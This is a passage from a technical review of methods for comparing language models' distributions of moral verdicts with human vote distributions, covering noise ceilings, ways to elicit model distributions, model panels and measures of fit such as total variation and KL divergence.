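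Lourie and colleagues also measured human performance, using a version of the F1 score that rates a predictor's single best guesses and gives every verdict equal weight. People scored 0.490 on the anecdotes, while the oracle's estimated score was 0.707. One person's accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of the noise ceiling, because a single voter is often in the minority, while the oracle has access to everyone's verdicts and can always pick the most popular one.

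### Splitting the voters in half

A simpler way to gauge the noise is to split the voters randomly into two groups, calculate the result for each, and measure how far apart the results are. Averaging over many random splits gives the split-half reliability of the data.

Dillion and colleagues did this to make sense of a significance test. The average gap between each model's ratings and the human averages was significantly greater than zero, but so was the 0.23-point average gap between random halves of the human ratings, in all 1,000 splits. A perfect model would therefore fail the same test, so failing it is not evidence that a model is misaligned.

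The size of the gap between the two halves is more informative. It is about twice the gap between a perfect predictor and the full sample, because each half is smaller than the full sample and both halves are noisy. A perfect predictor of the average rating would therefore miss the observed averages by about 0.12 points, for a mean squared error of around 0.02. The four models had mean squared errors between 0.57 and 1.92, so noise in the human averages accounts for only a few percent of their error.

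Split halves can also set a ceiling for correlations. If the two halves' results correlate at r across dilemmas, the reliability of the full sample is 2r/(1 + r), and a perfect predictor's expected correlation with the observed results is the square root of that reliability. With r = 0.8, the reliability is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94, so a model that correlates at 0.90 with such data is only 0.04 below the ceiling.

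The method misses errors that both halves share. If an early comment swayed everyone who came later, it swayed both halves alike, so they will agree closely on a result that doesn't reflect private opinion.

### How much the ceiling depends on the method

With very few votes, the choice of estimator can matter more than the choice of model. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied this using Reddit comments that people had labeled with emotions, not moral judgments. But the comments had about 3.4 annotators each, and some moral datasets have almost as few.

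Inoshita estimated how often even a perfect classifier would fail to guess a random annotator's label. With seven categories, using the observed label shares directly gave a minimum error of 26%, while an estimator that corrects for small samples gave 39%. The classifier being tested was wrong 38.8% of the time, so it had a lot of room to improve under the first estimate but none under the second.

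When Inoshita also varied how to handle careless answers, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged more widely, from 0.38 to 1.03. A share above 1 is impossible if the ceiling is right. The only claim that held under every method was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. Results for classifiers of offensive language and irony also depended on the estimator.

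Two of Inoshita's precautions apply equally to moral votes. One is to estimate the ceiling from some annotators and score the model on others, so that the ceiling isn't fitted to the noise in the test votes. The other is to replace the single Dirichlet distribution with a mixture of several, since one may not describe a dataset that combines near-unanimous items with evenly split ones. In simulations by Lourie and colleagues, this kind of mismatch hardly affected the oracle's score, but that result is less reassuring for data with three votes per item than for anecdotes with a median of eight. A cautious study of moral dilemmas would report the ceiling under more than one estimator.

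### How many votes to collect

The formula for the average error also gives the number of votes needed to reach a chosen error. To estimate an evenly split share to within 5 percentage points on average, a researcher needs (0.4/0.05)², or 64 votes. Getting to within 2 points takes 400. Halving the error takes four times as many votes, which explains why so few datasets offer precise shares. One small exception is in Scruples, where Lourie and colleagues had 1,000 more workers label 20 of the action pairs, enough to lower the average error for those pairs to about 1 point.

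Older advice suggested that far fewer votes were enough. In *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017) used 180 sentence pairs, each labeled by 1,000 workers for whether one sentence follows from the other. They added workers at random and measured how much the label shares differed from those of the full crowd. With 15 or 20 workers, the average KL divergence was already very low. A model trained on 20 workers' labels was as accurate as one trained on all 1,000.

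The answer depends on what the votes are for, as Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, showed with a similar language task. Kohli trained models on labels from between 3 and 100 annotators per item and compared the results with training on majority labels alone. Performance on two measures improved at different rates:

| Annotators per training item | Share of the improvement in KL divergence | Share of the improvement in entropy correlation |
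|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Entropy correlation measures whether a model is less certain about the items that divide people more. It needs more annotators than KL divergence because it depends on the size of the minority, while KL divergence depends mostly on the majority's share, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes. The same pattern appeared when Kohli trained models to predict whether people would judge chatbot conversations safe. Neither task was moral judgment, and Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to carry over to other tasks.

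These percentages describe votes used for training, and Kohli tested every model against 100 annotators. For a study that only tests a model, the correlation between the entropy of a few votes and the entropy of all 100 is more relevant. Kohli found that it was 0.44 with three votes, 0.74 with 10, and 0.85 with 20. So if a dataset has three votes per item, a model that predicted the 100-vote entropy perfectly would get a correlation of only 0.44, and a reader who didn't know this would probably call the model mediocre.

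When Kohli tested with 20 held-out annotators instead of 100, the average KL divergence of models trained on full label shares rose from 0.136 to 0.171. With K labels and n annotators, sampling noise alone should add about (K − 1)/(2n) in natural logarithms. For three labels, that is 0.05 with 20 annotators and 0.01 with 100, so nearly all of the increase could come from the smaller panel.

A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between more dilemmas and more votes on each. With 5,000 votes spread over 1,000 dilemmas, the researcher can estimate whether a model is more lenient than people overall, with a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points for those dilemmas. The researcher can also apply the correction for squared error, which needs only two votes per dilemma. But five votes per dilemma are too few to establish that the model is wrong about any particular one. Fifty dilemmas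 with 100 votes each are much better for that, though with so few dilemmas the results may depend on which ones the researcher picked.

All of these numbers assume independent votes, so they are too optimistic for the forum.

### Moral division or confusion

Extra votes make the observed split more precise, but we can't tell from them why people disagree, and some answers may come from carelessness or misreading. If 90% of attentive people accept an act and 15% of all voters answer at random, the expected split is 84/16, however many people vote. A model that predicts 90/10 would then look overconfident even though it describes considered opinion correctly.

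Inoshita tried to remove such noise by assuming that each annotator sometimes gives a random answer and estimating how often. The estimated noise rate was 26% for irony and 15% for offensiveness. After the correction, the minimum errors were almost equal, at 13.9% for irony and 13.7% for offensiveness, although irony had seemed more ambiguous before. Inoshita cautions that with so few annotators, it is hard to separate the effect of removing noise from the effect of correcting for small samples.

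The issue is central to a dispute over whether models understand reworded moral scenarios. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* used 30 scenarios from earlier research, along with new versions in which changing a few words altered the meaning. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. In all, 374 Americans rated either the originals or the new versions, and four models rated both. People and models received the same instructions, which warned that some behaviors would seem bizarre and that these were not errors.

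The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new versions. The changes shifted people's ratings by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. The paper concludes that models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning.

Dillion and colleagues replied that many of the new versions were too strange to have a meaningful human answer, and used their participants' confusion ratings to test whether confusion could explain the models' errors. Across four models, the average error was 1.08 points larger on the new versions than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the difference to 0.63, and also adjusting for how much people's ratings varied reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

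This supports part of the reply. Confusing scenarios seem to account for some of the models' poor performance, so a study that includes them will tend to exaggerate how badly models do on ordinary moral questions. But the final estimate rests on 30 pairs of scenarios, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08. The data are compatible with either no remaining difference or one as large as before any adjustment.

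The second adjustment is also debatable. Ratings can vary because people are confused or because they disagree about morality, and a model that does badly on contested questions has a real weakness. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of variability mixes noise in the human average with disagreement.

Some of the scenarios are hard to dismiss as confusing, including the clear sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners. People gave it an average of −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini gave it 3.81, almost the same as its rating for the version about wrongfully convicted prisoners. With nearly 190 people rating each version, the standard error of the human average is only about 0.2 points, so sampling noise can't explain a gap of about 5 points.

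Yet the same scenario shows how hard it is to interpret spread. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 2.93, the highest of all 60 versions. People may be divided about such a campaign, but some participants may also have misread "rightfully" as "wrongfully" and approved of what they thought they had read. A follow-up question about what the person in the scenario did would catch this mistake, but a clarity rating would not, because people who misread a sentence in this way don't find it confusing.

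Spread also differed between the two groups of participants. In the original experiment, the standard deviation averaged about 1.6 for the original scenarios and 2.2 for the new versions, above the 1.30 and 1.66 that Dillion and colleagues found. The difference is too consistent to be sampling error and may come from who took part or how they were asked. Neither BEST nor a split-half test would reveal it, since both measure noise within a single group of voters.

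Models may help researchers find unclear scenarios before a study begins. When Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-5 how confusing people would find each scenario, its estimates correlated at 0.81 with the human ratings, up from 0.31 for GPT-3.5. Researchers could use such estimates to decide which scenarios to rewrite. Letting the model they plan to test make the selection is risky, because it might screen out the scenarios it misunderstands.

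## Getting a distribution of verdicts from a model

When people vote on the brother's tuition, each person gives one verdict, and the spread comes from counting many people's verdicts. A model is a single system, so researchers have to choose another way to get a spread. They can ask the model the same question many times and count its answers, read the probabilities it assigns to the possible verdicts in a single answer, ask it to estimate how people would vote, have it play many different people, or poll several models.

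### Counting repeated answers

In **repeated sampling**, a researcher asks a model the same question many times, starting a new conversation each time, and counts the answers as votes. The answers can vary because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and at 0 the model always picks that token.

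For a one-word answer with two possible verdicts, a temperature of T changes a probability p into:

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1, it will answer "acceptable" 99.7% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 81% of the time at temperature 2. A tally of its answers therefore describes the model at only one temperature. Raising the temperature moves the share of "acceptable" answers toward 50% but never past it, so a higher temperature can't correct a model that favors the verdict most people reject.

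Repeated sampling measures how much a model's own verdict varies, and often the verdict hardly varies. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a test with travel destinations. Asking for one destination at a time gave nearly the same answer each time, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1. A single request for a whole distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations, with an entropy of about 4 bits.

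More repeats help detect rare verdicts, but they don't widen a narrow distribution. If a model gives a verdict 1% of the time, 32 repeats have a 72% chance of missing it.

### Reading the probabilities behind an answer

Some models let researchers see the probabilities themselves. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of 78 moral dilemmas, shows how this works. The models answered on a seven-point scale, and for each of the seven digits the researchers recorded ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the digit would come next. They then rescaled the seven probabilities to add up to 1:

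P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

When the answer is a single token and the model answers immediately, reading the model's probabilities for each answer gives the distribution that unlimited sampling at temperature 1 would produce. This removes sampling noise but does not correct lopsided probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that these probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion.

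The rescaling can also hide how often a model would avoid giving a verdict. Suppose a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.54, "unacceptable" 0.06, and openings such as "It depends" the remaining 0.40. Rescaling raises "acceptable" to 0.90 and drops the 0.40 from the results. A careful study would report how much probability it discarded.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't reveal its probabilities, so *Beyond Sycophancy* had to use 20 repeated answers instead. When a model is evenly split between two verdicts, 20 answers give an estimate of each verdict's share that is off by about 9 percentage points on average. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites earlier work showing that first-token probabilities can also differ substantially from the answers a model then writes.

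When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning may already have determined the verdict by the time it answers, so the probabilities it assigns to each verdict then describe only one line of reasoning. To estimate how often the model would reach the other verdict, a researcher has to run the whole process, including the reasoning, many times.

### Asking for an estimate of people's views

With **stated proportions**, the researcher asks a model what share of people would give each verdict. Dillion and colleagues told models to imagine that a sample of human participants had rated a scenario from −4 to 4, and to return nine probabilities adding up to 1. One query is enough, and temperature 0 is suitable because the answer itself contains the spread.

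The result depends on whom the question is about. The participants in this experiment were American, but the prompt mentioned only "human participants", so a model that answered for people worldwide would have scored lower because its answer described a different population.

A researcher can also ask a model for only the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, then draw a bell curve with those values and cut it off at the ends of the scale. This is easier for a model than filling in nine numbers, but a bell curve has only one peak. If half of people rated an act −4 and the other half 4, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 4, and the curve would put more people at the neutral point than at either end. This method therefore describes polarizing dilemmas worst. When there are only two verdicts, asking for the standard deviation adds nothing, because the share of people who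 choose one verdict already determines it.

### Describing opinions and simulating them

Meister and colleagues' coin-flip test showed that a model can report odds correctly and still give the wrong probabilities for heads and tails. The team ran the same comparison on real opinions, using 100 contested questions from US surveys, 100 from international surveys, and a new set of 235 books that 346 people had rated by how likely they were to read them. They asked five models to reproduce the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or women, in three ways: through token probabilities, by writing a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and by stating the proportions.

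The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' distributions and the human ones. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, so 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

| Model | Stated proportions | 30 written answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested | not tested |
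| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.363, better than any model scored with its unadjusted token probabilities. Adjusting the temperature closed most of the gap for the two GPT models but hardly helped Llama.

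Every model had a larger error when it simulated opinions in 30 written answers than when it stated their proportions, by between 9% (GPT-3.5) and 44% (Claude Opus). Some of this gap is sampling noise, since even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. If that noise is independent of a model's other errors, it would add very roughly 10% to the error. That could explain the whole gap for GPT-3.5 and about half of GPT-4's 21% gap, but only a small part of the gap for Claude Opus.

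Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers estimate the proportions for the US surveys and the books. The workers' average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.219 for Claude Opus. The best models did better than people, but Meister and colleagues don't find this very encouraging, because people are known to misjudge the views of their political opponents.

### Five methods on 144 moral scenarios

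The most direct evidence on moral judgments comes from Dillion and colleagues, who tested five methods on the same 144 scenarios. The first collected repeated ratings, using 500 tries per scenario at temperature 1. The second asked the model to state proportions, and the third asked it to state a mean and standard deviation. The fourth expanded on the third by also asking about the shape of the distribution, such as whether it was lopsided or had two peaks. The fifth, a hybrid, averaged the stated proportions with the bell curve from the stated mean and standard deviation.

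The distances are again total variation, now over the nine points of the scale:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Stated proportions | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Expanded version | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
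| Hybrid | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

A model that gave the same rating every time would have a distance of 1 minus the share of people who chose that rating. Repeated sampling therefore did about as well as always giving a rating that roughly 40% of people chose.

GPT-5 did best with stated proportions or the hybrid, which were half as far from the human distribution as its repeated ratings. With roughly 90 human ratings per scenario, even a perfect predictor would miss by about 0.1. GPT-5 missed by more, so it had room to improve. It was released in August 2025, and newer models may do better.

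Stated proportions were a poor choice for the other models. Qwen-3-32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The ranking of methods also changes under earth mover's distance, which accounts for how far ratings are misplaced along the scale. By that measure, stated proportions were worse than repeated sampling for both Qwen (1.92 against 1.16) and GPT-3.5 (1.61 against 1.43). Asking for a mean and standard deviation was safer, since it beat repeated sampling for all four models on both measures.

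The older GPT models were worse than GPT-5 at predicting which scenarios divide people. Their predicted standard deviations correlated with the human ones at 0.35 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.32 (GPT-3.5), compared with 0.53 for GPT-5. GPT-5's predictions still account for only about 28% of the variation in human disagreement between scenarios, although a perfect model would also fall short of 100% because the human figures are noisy.

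A weakness of this comparison is that it changed both the question and the way of collecting answers. The question in the repeated prompt was how ethical a scenario was, while in the others it was what people would say about the scenario. Repeated sampling may have done badly because it elicited the models' own verdicts, or because models can't produce a realistic spread one answer at a time.

### Family values in 32 countries

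A second experiment by Dillion and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They used 38 questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveyed at least 1,000 adults in each of 32 countries. This time the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, so every method was about people. For the 36 questions with fixed answer options, the distances from the pooled answers of all countries were:

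| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Demographic personas | not tested | 0.37 |
| Expanded version | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Hybrid | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Stated proportions | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Repeated sampling was still by far the worst, so the difference in wording can't fully explain this. The prompt may also encourage uniform answers. Each conversation starts fresh, so the best guess about a random participant is always the most popular answer. A model that always gives the best guess will give that answer 500 times, even if it can predict exactly how opinion is divided.

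The survey data came out in August 2025, after both models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorized these results. But this was the fifth round of the survey, and their training data may have included earlier rounds. The models' accuracy also varied by country. The United States was among the five countries where each model's estimates of average answers were closest, while France and Japan were among the five worst for both.

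### Playing many different people

A model given demographic personas answers as a series of people with different backgrounds. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama the sex, age, country, education, employment status, religion and urban or rural home of 500 real participants per country, and asked how each would answer. As the table shows, this method did better than repeated sampling but not better than any of the direct estimates. The correlation between Llama's answers and the participants' own was only 0.28.

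Personas leave out much of the disagreement because people with the same background disagree too. Two 45-year-old Catholic women with the same education may take opposite sides over the brother's tuition. If the model gives the same verdict for every persona with that background, its verdicts vary only between groups.

A model may also exaggerate those differences. In the book data from Meister and colleagues, 33% of Democrats' ratings were "very unlikely to read", compared with 13% when models played Democrats. "Very likely" made up 12% of the real Democrats' ratings and 25% of the models'. Personas can therefore produce a plausible overall spread while misrepresenting the groups within it, which comparing each group separately would reveal.

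### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning might help a model generate objections it would otherwise miss, or it might lead the model to settle on one answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three tasks outside ethics: detecting hate speech, labeling emotions and choosing the more helpful chatbot response.

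The study compared two kinds of model built on the same base models. Conventional models had learned from human feedback, which rewarded answers people preferred. Reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family had learned from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The conventional models either answered immediately or were told to think step by step, so with the reasoning models there were three kinds of reasoning. The study combined these with five model sizes, prompts with or without examples, and stated or sampled distributions, for a total of 60 setups.

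On items where people were closely divided, the reasoning models matched the split in human verdicts more closely than conventional models did in only 18% of comparisons. But step-by-step prompting improved the conventional models in 70% of comparisons. Making the reasoning models think longer rarely made a significant difference.

Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and its conventional counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the labeling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. The conventional model's output focused more on how people's backgrounds differ.

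The case against reasoning models is weaker than it looks from the 18% alone. On randomly chosen items, they came closer in 62% of comparisons. On the divided items, when the prompt included no examples, they had a larger average error than step-by-step prompting on all five datasets, but a smaller one than answering immediately, without reasoning, on four of them.

Choosing divided items also rewards hedging. On each item, between a third and a half of people took the minority side, so a model that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. The average errors were between 19 and 29 points for every kind of reasoning. Reasoning models may have done badly here because they hedge less, even if they know as much about people as other models do.

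Stated proportions beat sampling in 98% of comparisons on these items, but that result is weak evidence about repeated moral verdicts because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would have given the majority's answer every time.

Tests of other models since then have been mixed:

- *SimBench* (2025), which combines 20 datasets including moral decisions, found no benefit from giving models more computation when they answer.
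- In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), reasoning by two Qwen 3 models didn't consistently improve the match with survey answers, and sometimes worsened it.
- *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of shopping decisions, found that prompts for explicit reasoning steadily worsened the match by narrowing the range of responses.
- *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the opposite for predictions about individual survey respondents. With reasoning switched on, the ratio of Gemma 4's variance to the human variance rose from 0.83 to 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

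Only one of these studies includes moral decisions, and it also covers much else. A study of moral dilemmas should therefore test its models with reasoning both on and off.

### Why a panel of models is not a panel of people

A researcher could also put each dilemma to many models and count one vote from each. The result will resemble a poll of people only if the models differ from one another as people do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The test used three datasets of 1,000 items, and each item had labels from 100 people.

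Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the human majority, and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. If k models have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as this many independent ones:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, the correlation between the models' errors (φ) was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The other two datasets gave 2.4 and 2.5. With the same correlation as the main dataset, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Models from different developers also made similar errors, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

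This figure should be compared with the equivalent for people rather than with nine, because people's "errors" are also correlated by this measure. Many people depart from the majority on a divisive item, and few do on an easy one. Kohli found that ten randomly drawn human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The models' votes were therefore worth about half as much as people's.

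The panel did worst on the items with the least human agreement, which matter most for studying disagreement. Its average total variation distance from the human labels was 0.35 on the third of items with the least agreement and 0.19 on the third with the most. A random sample of nine people would differ from the true shares by only about 0.18 on average, even if opinion were split equally three ways.

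Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked how many random people would describe human opinion as accurately as a panel of 32 language models. The expected squared error of m random people is J/m, where J is the average over items of 1 − Σh² and h is the share of people who chose each label. Dividing J by the panel's squared error gives the equivalent number of people. The 32 models were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the same three language datasets, and to 1.5 people on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Adding more models like these would raise the language figures only slightly, to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

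Choosing a panel's models carefully helps a little. When Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two that duplicated the others, the panel came closer to the human distribution in every case. Some of the replacements were much less accurate on their own.

These results mean that a panel's split is a poor estimate of the human split, but they don't prove that the models can't predict where people disagree. Each model had to give one label per item at temperature 0. If every model could predict the share of people who chose each label, and gave the most popular label, the panel would show no disagreement.

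These experiments didn't involve moral judgments, but there are signs of a similar problem with them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models were more similar to one another than human annotators were in the moral principles they chose to justify their judgments. This finding is about reasons rather than verdicts, so the effective number of votes in a panel judging moral dilemmas is still unknown.

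### Matching the method to the question

A study of a model's behavior should sample its answers repeatedly, with the temperature and reasoning settings that its users get. If 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the tuition case and all of them are told that the refusal is acceptable, the model's verdicts are uniform in practice, no matter how well it could have described public opinion. When the model answers immediately with a single token, researchers can use token probabilities instead, which requires less computation.

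Asking a model what proportion of people would give each verdict is the better test of whether it knows how people divide. For weaker models and rating scales, researchers can ask for a mean and standard deviation instead. Personas test the narrower ability to connect views with backgrounds. A panel of models mainly shows how much the models differ from one another.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models were usually more accurate when they estimated the distribution directly than when they simulated people's answers, but models trained specifically on human behavior tended to do better at simulation. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it simulated people and last when it stated the distribution.

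The most informative design for a moral dilemma is to ask the same model for its own verdict, for the verdict of a randomly chosen person, and for the share of people who would give each verdict. The first two questions are each repeated many times. Asking about a random person shows whether the model can simulate a disagreement that it can describe. If it correctly estimates a 60/40 split on the tuition dilemma but gives the same answer for every random person, it is failing to turn an accurate estimate into varied answers.

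## Choosing a measure of fit

For each dilemma, a researcher needs a formula to score the gap between the distribution of human votes and the distribution of a model's verdicts. Choosing one reasonable formula over another can change which of two models appears closer to people. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) notes that the field has no definitive standard and reports five measures side by side.

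In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of people who give verdict i, qᵢ is the model's share, and Σ is the sum over verdicts.

### Differences between shares

With two verdicts, the simplest measure is the absolute difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable", which Russo and colleagues used. **Total variation distance** extends it to any number of verdicts:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

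Total variation distance is ½ the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and humans' answer distributions. It runs from 0 to 1, and a distance of 0.2 means that 20% of the model's answers would have to change for the distributions to match. Some papers, such as *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), leave out the ½, which doubles every value, and call the result Manhattan distance.

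Merging verdicts can shrink this distance but never increase it, because errors within a merged group disappear. A score on the Reddit forum's five verdicts is therefore not comparable with a score on two.

The **Brier score** on vote shares squares the differences before adding them up:

Brier = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The score runs from 0 to 2, and with two verdicts it is twice the squared gap. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* describes the score as particularly sensitive to overconfident predictions, but this is true only when overconfidence produces the largest gaps, since a model that is 30 points too certain gets the same score as one that is 30 points too hesitant.

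### Measures based on logarithms

**Cross-entropy**, which Lourie and colleagues used on Scruples, depends on how probable the model makes the verdicts that people gave:

cross-entropy = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

It has no upper limit. Subtracting its lowest possible value, the entropy of the human votes, gives the **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence**:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The two measures rank models identically on the same votes, since they differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model. KL divergence is easier to interpret, but its value depends on which distribution comes first, and papers differ on which they put first.

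Both measures become infinite if a model gives zero probability to a verdict that anyone chose. This often happens when the probabilities are estimated by repeated sampling. A model that answers "acceptable" 95% of the time will give that answer in all of 32 samples about one time in five, and a single dissenting human vote then makes the score infinite. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small constant to every share, but the constant largely determines the score. If people split 60/40 and all the model's answers agree with the majority, adding 0.001 gives a KL divergence of 2.1 (in natural logarithms), while adding one ten-billionth gives 8.5.

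The **Jensen-Shannon distance** avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS distance = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

The Jensen-Shannon distance is always finite because the average of the two distributions includes every verdict that either side gave (*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). It is also the same in both directions, and with base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1, according to *SHALA-LLM* (2026). *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses a Jensen-Shannon measure instead of KL divergence because it is symmetric and has an upper limit.

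Some papers report the Jensen-Shannon *divergence*, which is the square of the distance. The difference is large for small values. For example, a divergence of 0.08 is a distance of about 0.28.

### When measures disagree

Suppose 80% of people find an act acceptable. One model answers "acceptable" 99% of the time, and another answers at random, like a coin. The measures split evenly over which is closer to people:

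| Measure | Model at 99% | Coin | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.19 | 0.30 | model at 99% |
| Brier score | 0.07 | 0.18 | model at 99% |
| KL divergence, model first | 0.18 | 0.22 | model at 99% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.93 | 0.69 | coin |
| KL divergence, people first | 0.43 | 0.19 | coin |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.29 | 0.27 | coin |

(Cross-entropy and KL divergence are in natural logarithms, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is in base 2.)

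The disagreement comes from how each measure treats the 20% who object. The model at 99% gives their verdict 1%, which is 19 points too low and 20 times too small. The coin gives it 50%, which is 30 points too high but only 2.5 times too large. Total variation depends on the difference in points, while cross-entropy depends on the ratio and so heavily penalizes a model for nearly ruling out a verdict that people often give. On this dilemma, the confident model would have scored better than the coin on cross-entropy if it had answered "acceptable" 96% of the time instead of 99%.

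The better measure depends on the use. Someone estimating a poll result needs to know the error in percentage points. Cross-entropy is more suitable for detecting that a chatbot almost never voices a common minority view. KL divergence with the model's distribution first is a poor choice for that purpose because it hardly penalizes a model for leaving out a verdict.

Total variation distance can also reward overconfidence when there are few votes. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) calls it a proper scoring rule, which means that a predictor gets the best average score by giving its honest estimate. This holds if researchers know the human shares exactly, but it can fail with a handful of votes. If 90% of the public accepts an act and five people vote, a model that correctly predicts 90% will be off by 0.12 on average. A model that predicts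 100% will be off by only 0.10, because five voters are unanimous more often than not. Squared error and cross-entropy don't reward this overconfidence, so they are safer measures for data with five votes per item, such as the action pairs in Scruples.

### Why agreement with the majority is a bad standard

Many papers avoid these choices by scoring models against the most common label. Plank's 2022 review found that most papers introducing methods for learning from disagreement still did this. Baan and colleagues show that this approach can fail badly when the score is a calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often its top answer matches the most common label.

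One study tested RoBERTa, an older language model, on sentence pairs that 100 people had each labeled, and compared it with a perfect predictor that gave the exact share of people who chose each label. The perfect predictor's top answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only about 75% because people disagreed. The measure counted this gap between accuracy and confidence as an error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa. The perfect predictor could have improved its score only by giving incorrect label shares.

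Baan and colleagues then adjusted RoBERTa's temperature, which softened all its probabilities. The calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the human labels only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The average fell so little because the adjustment reduced both the number of pairs on which RoBERTa was badly wrong and the number on which it was almost exactly right.

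### What an average hides

Averaging even a good measure across cases can hide whether a model overstates or understates human agreement. Suppose 90% of people accept one act and 50% accept another. A model that answers "acceptable" 90% of the time for both acts matches people on the first and is off by 40 percentage points on the second. A model that answers "acceptable" 50% of the time for both is off by 40 points on the first and matches people on the second. Both have an average error of 20 points, although one overstates agreement and the other understates it.

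The **signed entropy gap**, which Baan and colleagues introduced under another name, tells them apart:

entropy gap = H(model) − H(people)

With two verdicts, the gap runs from −1 to 1 bit. It is negative when the model's verdicts are more concentrated than people's and positive when they are more spread out. In the example, the model at 90% has gaps of 0 and −0.53, and the evenly divided model has gaps of 0.53 and 0. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* averages the absolute values of such gaps, which would give both models 0.27 and hide that they differ from people in opposite directions.

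Keeping the sign, however, can let positive and negative gaps cancel out, as they would for a model that split 100/0 over the tuition and 60/40 over the salesperson. Sorting the dilemmas into bands by consensus score and reporting the gap for each band fixes this. Overconfidence then appears as a negative gap in the bands where people are divided, and false division as a positive gap in the bands where they agree.

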